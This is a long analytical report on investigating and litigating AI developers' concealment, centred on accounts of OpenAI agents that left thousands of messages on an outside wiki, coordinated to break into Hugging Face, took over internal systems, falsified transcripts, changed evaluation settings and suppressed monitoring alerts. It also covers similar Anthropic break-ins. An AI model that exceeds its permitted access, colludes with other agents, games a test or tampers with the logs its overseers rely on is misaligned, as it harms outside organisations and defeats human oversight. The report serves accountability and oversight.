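Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

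OpenAI denied part of this. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so a report on the break-in would not have covered it, and that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents.

Willison rightly calls OpenAI's denial "quite narrow". OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of "the incident", while the sources described resistance to a wider inquiry, so both accounts could be true. Some later coverage also went beyond Reuters's reporting. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, which the Reuters article does not say.

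Lawyers can have ordinary reasons for keeping an investigation narrow, such as finishing it quickly or limiting what future plaintiffs can demand. An investigator would want to read the lawyers' advice, but privilege would probably protect it. OpenAI also says its lawyers retained outside experts to help them, including the security company CrowdStrike. It could try to withhold some of those experts' work too.

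The sources' account implies that officials knew by August, but some staff may have known in June. According to Nolan, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki, and the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July. Seetharaman and Satter, however, say the employees visited after the episode. The times in the server logs should show whether the visits came before or after the activity stopped. An engineer may also have stopped the agents in June and never told an executive.

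OpenAI has given a reason for its silence, but its statement of 5 September gave no date. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company considered the wiki a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish a framework for reporting them.

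This explanation has some merit. Nine days before the wiki story, OpenAI's blog post had described "rare cases" in which agents in training left messages for one another on external systems, and had given a hypothetical example that it called "highly representative". A careful reader could have learned that agents were leaving such messages, but not that they had done so thousands of times on a stranger's website. The cases may have been rare as a share of all training runs, but few readers would have guessed the scale from the word "rare".

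The explanation also leaves out the people who ran the sites. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

Willison doubts that there was a cover-up, because the evidence was on the public internet. His objection is reasonable, but almost nobody visited the wiki, and researchers did not find the messages until late August.

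### What OpenAI told governments

Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident to the public. Without such a duty, a prosecutor or plaintiff would need to find a false statement or a half-truth, and could look for one in the company's answers to Congress.

On 10 August members of Congress asked OpenAI about its agents' unauthorised behaviour, including how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them (Casar, 2026). OpenAI also declined to hand over the logs. If Reuters' sources are right, some officials already knew about the wiki by then. Still, the footnote seems evasive rather than false, and members of Congress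 who write letters on their own authority cannot compel an answer.

The European Union may have a clearer case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days for most incidents and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the story was published, OpenAI had told a regulator what it was keeping from the public, which can be lawful. If it arrived afterwards, the Commission could ask when the 15 days began, to determine whether the report was late.

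By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four of them were Australian government bodies. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and said that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The number covers everything from minor misuse upwards, so it doesn't mean that agents hacked 100 organisations. Each recipient now has a dated notice from OpenAI, and perhaps server logs that an investigator can compare with it.

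### The METR and Redwood investigation

The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, beginning with a two-day visit in late July. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts on the third visit. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the hacking test scored them.

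OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. These dates excluded the events of May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. So the investigators produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but were not asked to establish who at OpenAI had known about it, which was the most important question for a case about concealment.

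OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

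Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out. Anyone who wants to use their findings in court should repeat the analysis with another company's model and have people read the most important passages.

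### Altered transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents deliberately created false entries in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. Every alteration the team found was a small, obvious test. Agents also tried to change records afterwards. The investigators saw no case in which this corrupted the original source of the transcripts, but they could not rule it out. They also had no transcripts from the days leading up to 19 July, when agents gained much greater control of OpenAI's systems.

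By July, it was no longer safe to assume that OpenAI's models could not change their own transcripts. The known alterations are too minor to cast doubt on the main account, which Hugging Face's records support. A case that relied on a single line of one transcript would be much weaker, and a company could fairly challenge it.

Investigators should look for a second record that the agent could not have reached, such as the logs of the organisation it attacked. They should be equally cautious about evaluation settings, because agents changed some of them on 19 July. A low score might reflect tampering by the model rather than a weak test chosen by staff.

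OpenAI now knows that its agents can write false entries, though such entries do not show that anyone at the company meant to destroy evidence. If the company left important logs accessible to its agents and then lost the logs, it would struggle to argue in court that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve them. METR argued in October that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

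### How independent the investigation was

Casar dismissed the arrangement as "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, made the same criticism but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI.

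Rebuilding the software server in July cleared the earlier message board, but OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage. It also kept the main model in restricted storage, so an investigator with legal powers might still be able to test it. The comparison with destroyed wreckage therefore overstates the loss of evidence.

Krueger's point is stronger, and METR largely concedes it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had been forthcoming and shared extra data at their request. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis.

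There is no sign that the investigators softened any finding about the agents. Their report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and acknowledges its own gaps. The limited scope was a bigger problem than any loyalty to OpenAI, because no investigator could have reported on events they were not allowed to examine. METR has since had longer access. One of its employees and one from Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

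### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic also announced in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

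Anthropic did somewhat better than OpenAI. It found these break-ins itself, whereas outsiders found the wiki. It also published the number of sessions it had searched, which an investigator could check. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, had missed the break-ins when they happened, and the public has only the company's account of when its staff first noticed them. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) judged that neither company's reply to Congress was transparent enough.

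### Late disclosure and hidden capabilities

If everything Reuters' sources said about the wiki is true, OpenAI's officials kept quiet for weeks about embarrassing behaviour that had caused trouble for strangers. That would be a good reason to distrust the company's next announcement, but it would not show that OpenAI had hidden a dangerous capability. Editing an open wiki takes little skill, and Satter and Seetharaman note that the behaviour "falls short of hacking". The agents also ignored their restrictions and worked together, which is more worrying, but it is better evidence of what they tend to do than of how much harm they can cause.

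The takeover of the software server is a better candidate for concealment. By 5 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents could find an unknown flaw in real software and use it to gain administrator control. It told the software's maker the next day and the public a month later. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, which could explain some of the delay. That practice would not explain it if OpenAI had understated what its models could do during that month.

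An investigator should therefore collect everything OpenAI said between 5 July and 6 August about its models' hacking ability and containment. Axios reported on 28 July that the company was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, so its briefings to officials would be especially important. If a briefing claimed that agents always stayed inside their test environments, the responders' files would contradict it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI made such a claim.

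Casar also asked how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, when, and who had decided. In his September letter he listed this among the questions the company had not answered. A dated rating could connect the agents' behaviour to what OpenAI believed they were capable of. California, which sued the company in November over the Hugging Face break-in, may be able to demand it.

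## Subpoenas and court discovery against AI developers

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. The state had served an investigative subpoena on the company 47 days earlier and was unhappy with what it received. The state says it had to write its complaint with almost none of OpenAI's internal records, which it can now seek through discovery.

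### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations on "information and belief", which means the state thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. The allegations concern different steps in the proof.

| Link | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI knew | Its models could be destructive and deceptive, and it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment | Early signals should have led to an earlier response, but the leaders in charge in July did not know about the agents' message board |
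| What it assured the public | It tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight | It has published a detailed technical report and an independent one since the break-in |
| What it did | It removed safeguards from models in testing, broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that it could not contain the models | It has strengthened safeguards across its research systems |
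| How it treated investigators | It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about | It has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office |

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than its competitors', but it does not rebut the claim that the company's assurances were misleading.

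"Ignored or missed" covers two states of mind. If staff ignored the signs, they may have been reckless, but if they missed them, they were at most negligent. Bonta was less careful in his newsletter of 22 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", which implies that somebody had seen them.

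Some of the state's evidence dates from after the attack. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. This evidence supports an order to change how OpenAI tests models now, but it doesn't show what anyone at the company knew in July unless the underlying research was already under way.

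California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI left more than 50 incidents undisclosed. But the state does not quote the admission, and "lost control" may be the state's phrase rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI could also have described several incidents in one disclosure, or left out cases in which an agent broke a rule but did no damage. A list of when each incident happened, when staff discovered it and whom they told would resolve most of these uncertainties. The state says OpenAI refused to provide that kind of detail.

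According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Tobacco companies in Minnesota similarly began by offering only documents they had already produced in other cases. External communications can prove what OpenAI told people, but they are poor evidence of what its staff believed. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the state, its public statements about the importance of transparency are hard to take as sincere. That seems right, although 47 days is a short time to collect and review records on this scale, and companies often produce them in stages.

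California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how well it contained its models, not about how well they could hack. The state itself says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Proving all of this would therefore not show that OpenAI hid a dangerous capability. Discovery could still turn up evidence that it did, since the same files should contain the models' test results and the dates on which staff saw them.

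The complaint is the latest reported step in the case. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's first formal answer may not come until mid-December or later. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts the suit will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial.

### Claims that need less proof of intent

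California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. It did not sue for common-law fraud, which would have required it to prove that OpenAI knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

"Fraudulent" has a weaker meaning in the Unfair Competition Law than in ordinary fraud. The state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. In the 2009 *Tobacco II Cases*, brought by smokers, the California Supreme Court explained that a plaintiff seeking an injunction under this law need not prove that the company knew its statement was false. OpenAI could therefore still lose even if it sincerely believed that its test environments were secure.

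The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, which bans false safety statements but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption and applies to any misleading business practice.

According to Vinyas, the state also counts the agents' impersonation of others and use of stolen credentials as fraudulent acts by OpenAI. This argument is novel. In an ordinary fraud case, a court would have to decide whose intent mattered when a model gave false information to an outside server without being told to by any employee. A claim that does not depend on intent may let the court avoid that question.

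A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The state argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed other people's use of their property and that its testing endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet. A nuisance can arise from negligence, but California courts have sometimes required more than negligence. In a 2017 case, an appeals court held paint companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could argue that it never promoted anything comparable.

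Nuisance claims against other industries have had mixed results. In 2021 a judge in Orange County, California, rejected one against several opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not shown that the companies' marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. California may find causation easier to prove in the Hugging Face case because both companies agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

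The penalties could be small or large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading message that reached a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The state also wants an injunction and the profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

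Other states have framed their cases differently. Florida sued OpenAI in June, naming chief executive Sam Altman personally. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, which would ordinarily require Florida to prove a guilty state of mind. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these states filed separately but used the same lawyers and long identical passages. Their suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

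Four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as Bonta's suit, but private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about.

### The FTC's demands

The Federal Trade Commission has not sued, but it confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials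 and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Curi's account of the contents comes from one unnamed person. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further. If the account is accurate, the FTC has asked for both kinds of evidence a deception case needs: marketing materials that show what the company told customers, and incident files that show what it had seen by then.

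The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. Records held by outsiders, such as evaluators or customers, would be especially useful because the developer cannot revise or delete them.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the latest reported step in its AI safety probe, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was presenting its stock-market listing that day. Investors' lawyers would compare any testimony with what the company told prospective shareholders.

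The FTC may still be interested, even though there has been little news since October. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* describes the standing resolution that lets FTC staff issue such demands in "nonpublic investigations" involving AI. A company can ask the agency to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which usually makes the dispute public.

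### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can test a developer's model, which no American agency has clear authority to do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code.

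The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives a misleading answer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show only that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it could fine a developer for a careless answer about its test results without proving that anyone lied.

European rules on privilege may also help investigators. In 2010, in a competition case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, the European Court of Justice held that privilege did not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers from the European Commission. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could obtain a message from OpenAI's general counsel even if it is privileged in the United States.

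The main obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered the agents' break-ins. It would be a weaker defence for any agents that ran on a model already on sale in Europe, and it would not excuse a false answer about a released model.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

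### Chat logs and deleted books

Private plaintiffs have already obtained a great deal of information from OpenAI in lawsuits unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The New York Times, other publishers and groups of authors sued it in federal court for training models on their work without permission.

The first major dispute was over deleted chats, which OpenAI normally erased within about 30 days after users deleted them. The publishers feared losing evidence that people had used ChatGPT to get around their paywalls. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this violated the privacy of users who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September.

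The publishers also asked for 120 million conversations from the logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

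In a concealment case, a developer would have a weaker privacy objection, because transcripts of internal tests usually contain no customer secrets. But a random sample of transcripts might be of little use. Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions and found break-ins at three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single session, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. An investigator looking for rare successes should ask for an index of all the runs and then choose which transcripts to read.

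In 2022, before the lawsuits began, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books taken from the pirate library LibGen. It first said it had deleted them because it had stopped using them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion and to let the authors' lawyers question its in-house lawyers. In her view, OpenAI could not offer a reason for the deletion and then use privilege to stop the authors from testing it. She also held that the company had put its state of mind in dispute by arguing that it had acted in good faith.

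OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. The district judge was free to overturn the order, so it is weak authority for other cases. Still, any company that defends itself by describing what its lawyers concluded takes the same risk. An AI developer might say it left a test result out of a system card because its lawyers concluded that its safety framework did not cover the result. An investigator could then argue that the company must disclose what the lawyers were told.

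### Testimony about safety review at OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI called the suit baseless. The case produced sworn evidence about safety reviews that outsiders had known about only from press reports and a book.

In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors two years earlier. In it, he accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a consistent pattern of lying. Many of the examples came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of them with the other people involved. Investigators can use a memo like this to decide whom to question next, but it is weak proof of the events it describes.

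Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. She testified that Altman's statement was untrue.

Altman might have misunderstood something a lawyer said, and an argument about whether a model needed review doesn't show that the model was dangerous. The testimony is useful because Murati checked with a named person. If the same thing happened with an alarming test result, an investigator could question all three people separately and compare their answers with their messages from that week.

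### When lawyers edit research

A company can lose privilege over communications with its lawyers under the crime-fraud exception. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users of its social networks. She applied it to communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers, apparently to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were routine discussions between lawyers and clients and that nobody had deleted any research findings.

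The ruling resembles the one that opened the tobacco industry's legal files, but it concerned much more recent research at a technology company. Lawyers at an AI developer will often have good reasons to edit a report. If a researcher writes that a model "can build a bioweapon" when it has only passed a virology quiz, a lawyer should ask for a more accurate sentence. But telling the researcher to delete the quiz score could suggest concealment. An investigator who wants a judge to review such legal advice in private first needs some evidence that a result was removed, such as two drafts with the result missing from the later one.

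### A model document request

Investigators can use the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) as a starting point for their own requests. Issued to OpenAI in August, it contains 16 requests about the July break-in. It asks the company to name every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why. But several requests ask for "all Documents relating to" a broad subject, so OpenAI could object that they are too burdensome, and none specifically asks for drafts of the company's public statements.

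The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI covered the company's public statements better. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists requests for all public statements about the capabilities, limitations and risks of OpenAI's products.

The request below combines the two approaches. It is addressed to the hypothetical developer whose system card reported that a model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks but left out the later run in which it solved 58. The request covers 1 February to 30 April, which includes both runs, the card's publication on 2 April and the weeks afterwards.

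| Request | Why the investigator asks | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| An index of every hacking evaluation, with the date, checkpoint, settings, score and people who opened the result | It reveals runs that the card left out | Compiling it is too much work, or lawyers chose the entries |
| Settings, marking rules and full transcripts for both runs, including discarded attempts | They show whether the model really solved the tasks, and why the scores differed | The transcripts would teach others how to hack |
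| The tested and released checkpoints, preserved and available for supervised testing | Independent testers can repeat both runs | The model is the company's most valuable secret, and access could expose it to theft |
| All drafts of the card's hacking section, with comments and edit history | They show whether somebody removed the 58, and who | Lawyers reviewed the drafts |
| The launch-review file, with attendance lists, approvals and any exemption from review | It identifies people who had both the result and the draft card | It contains commercial plans |
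| Messages about the two runs or the 50% threshold, sent or received by the testers, the card's writers and whoever approved the launch | They are the best evidence of what people believed | The search is too broad and will catch private conversations |
| The safety framework then in force, and every document interpreting the threshold | A memo from before the launch would support an honest disagreement | The interpretation was legal advice |
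| Concerns that staff raised about the tests or the card, and the company's replies | A warning makes it harder to claim that nobody noticed | Staff raised them in confidence |
| Statements about the model's hacking ability to governments, investors, customers and outside testers | The company may have told one audience what it hid from another | Some of the briefings are classified or covered by other parties' confidentiality agreements |
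| Deletion schedules, the date and scope of any legal hold, and a list of relevant records lost since 1 February | It helps to distinguish routine deletion from destruction of evidence | Instructions from lawyers about preserving records are privileged |

The investigator should ask for the index first. It contains no hacking instructions or legal advice, and the developer's testing software probably stores most of the entries already. Minnesota's lawyers used a similar list to request tobacco documents by name.

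A developer may reasonably object to disclosure on security grounds, since transcripts of successful attacks could help criminals and a stolen copy of the model could do more harm. To limit these risks, a court can let a few approved experts read the transcripts on the company's premises and test the checkpoint on its computers while the investigator's staff watch. The experts could report the scores without the methods. The security objection would be much less convincing if the developer had already given an outside evaluator the same access.

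The company's best argument against the request for messages is that complying would be too burdensome. The investigator can answer this by naming perhaps ten people and limiting the first search to the period from 10 March, when the second run took place, to 2 April. In one of its narrower requests, Alabama asked for "Documents sufficient to ascertain" the losses from the break-in. Similar wording would work for the attendance lists, because the investigator needs to know who attended, not to have every calendar invitation.

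The investigator should insist on a log of everything the company withholds as privileged. Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to list the date, author, recipients and subject of each document, and to redact only the privileged part where it can. In the invented case, a lawyer's comment on the draft card might stay secret, but the company would still have to hand over the sentence about the 58, the name of the employee who deleted it and the time of the edit.

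## Whistleblowers at AI companies

A document request works only if the investigator knows roughly what to ask for. An employee can tell investigators which database holds the discarded test runs, or that the testers argued about the results in a chat channel rather than by email. Minnesota spent sixteen months fighting for indexes of tobacco documents, and a helpful insider could have identified some of those documents much sooner.

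Insiders can also explain what a phrase meant. Suppose the tester in the invented case, where the model solved 58 of 100 hacking tasks, had written only "58, so we're over." An investigator would probably read that as an admission that the model had crossed the company's 50% threshold, but the tester might have meant that the run had exceeded its computing budget. A colleague from the same team would know which meaning was intended.

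Above all, insiders can describe things that left no record. Test logs show only the tests that staff ran. If a team proposed a biology test and a manager, worried about the likely result, told them in the corridor to drop it, only a person could report that. Jeffrey Wigand's most damaging claim about the tobacco industry concerned a private conversation, whereas Boeing's engineers put their doubts about MCAS in emails.

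### What makes testimony strong

An insider's statement is easier to check if it says who did what and when. In the invented case, an insider might say, "I ran the second test on 10 March, it scored 58, and I told the launch manager the next morning." An investigator could check this against the test log and the manager's messages from 11 March. If the insider said only "Everyone knew the card was sanitised," that might well be true, but the investigator would have no particular person to question or record to look up.

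If the records confirm most of a witness's story, the part that left no record becomes easier to believe. A complaint that an employee wrote while still on good terms with the company is also stronger evidence than the same complaint written after a dismissal.

The company's lawyers will question the whistleblower's motives. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a current employee may want to shift the blame. Money can also be a motive, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. These motives don't make the testimony false, but an investigator should be cautious about relying on any part of it that no record supports.

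*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account could be very important if the records support it.

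The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, so it is second-hand at best. An investigator would want the employees' names, the dates and any written warning. If the executives did answer that way, they had heard about a risk and put the schedule first. That would be good evidence that they were reckless about containing the models, but not that they hid what the models could do. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress on 31 August left out the warnings. Whether that was misleading depends on what Congress had asked.

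OpenAI has since given the warning some indirect support. In late October it announced that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. So better monitoring would probably have helped, although it is easier to catch an attack one has already studied.

### Robinson and Coxon

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

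"Broken" is a judgement about culture. It deserves some weight because of Robinson's job, but it does not identify a false sentence in any report. Robinson could still be an excellent witness to concealment, because the person in charge of the safety reports should know what the drafts contained, who asked for changes and which results arrived too late to include. An investigator should ask about those drafts before asking about the culture.

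Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and later testified publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This warning is even further from evidence of concealment, because it is partly a forecast about future models and Anthropic has not kept the general danger secret. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Coxon's view that the companies are irresponsible may rest on specific things Coxon saw at work, which investigators could usefully ask about under oath.

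Earlier resignations were similar. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," Fortune (2024) reported. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, described "pressures to set aside what matters most," according to Tech Brew (2026). Several such complaints from safety staff are a good reason to examine how a company reviewed a particular launch, but they cannot show what the reviewers knew.

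### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that three safety team members it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to place outside safety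 auditors inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a report that the researchers addressed a letter to three internal OpenAI bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Each of them gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
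- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but they never finished doing so.
- Balesni said he believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

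OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

According to reporting later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

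Because the chats used disappearing messages, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets. Many people who work in security use that setting by habit. But Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so the company by then had a duty to preserve records about the break-in and could reasonably object if employees discussed it in disappearing messages. It is not publicly known whether they did.

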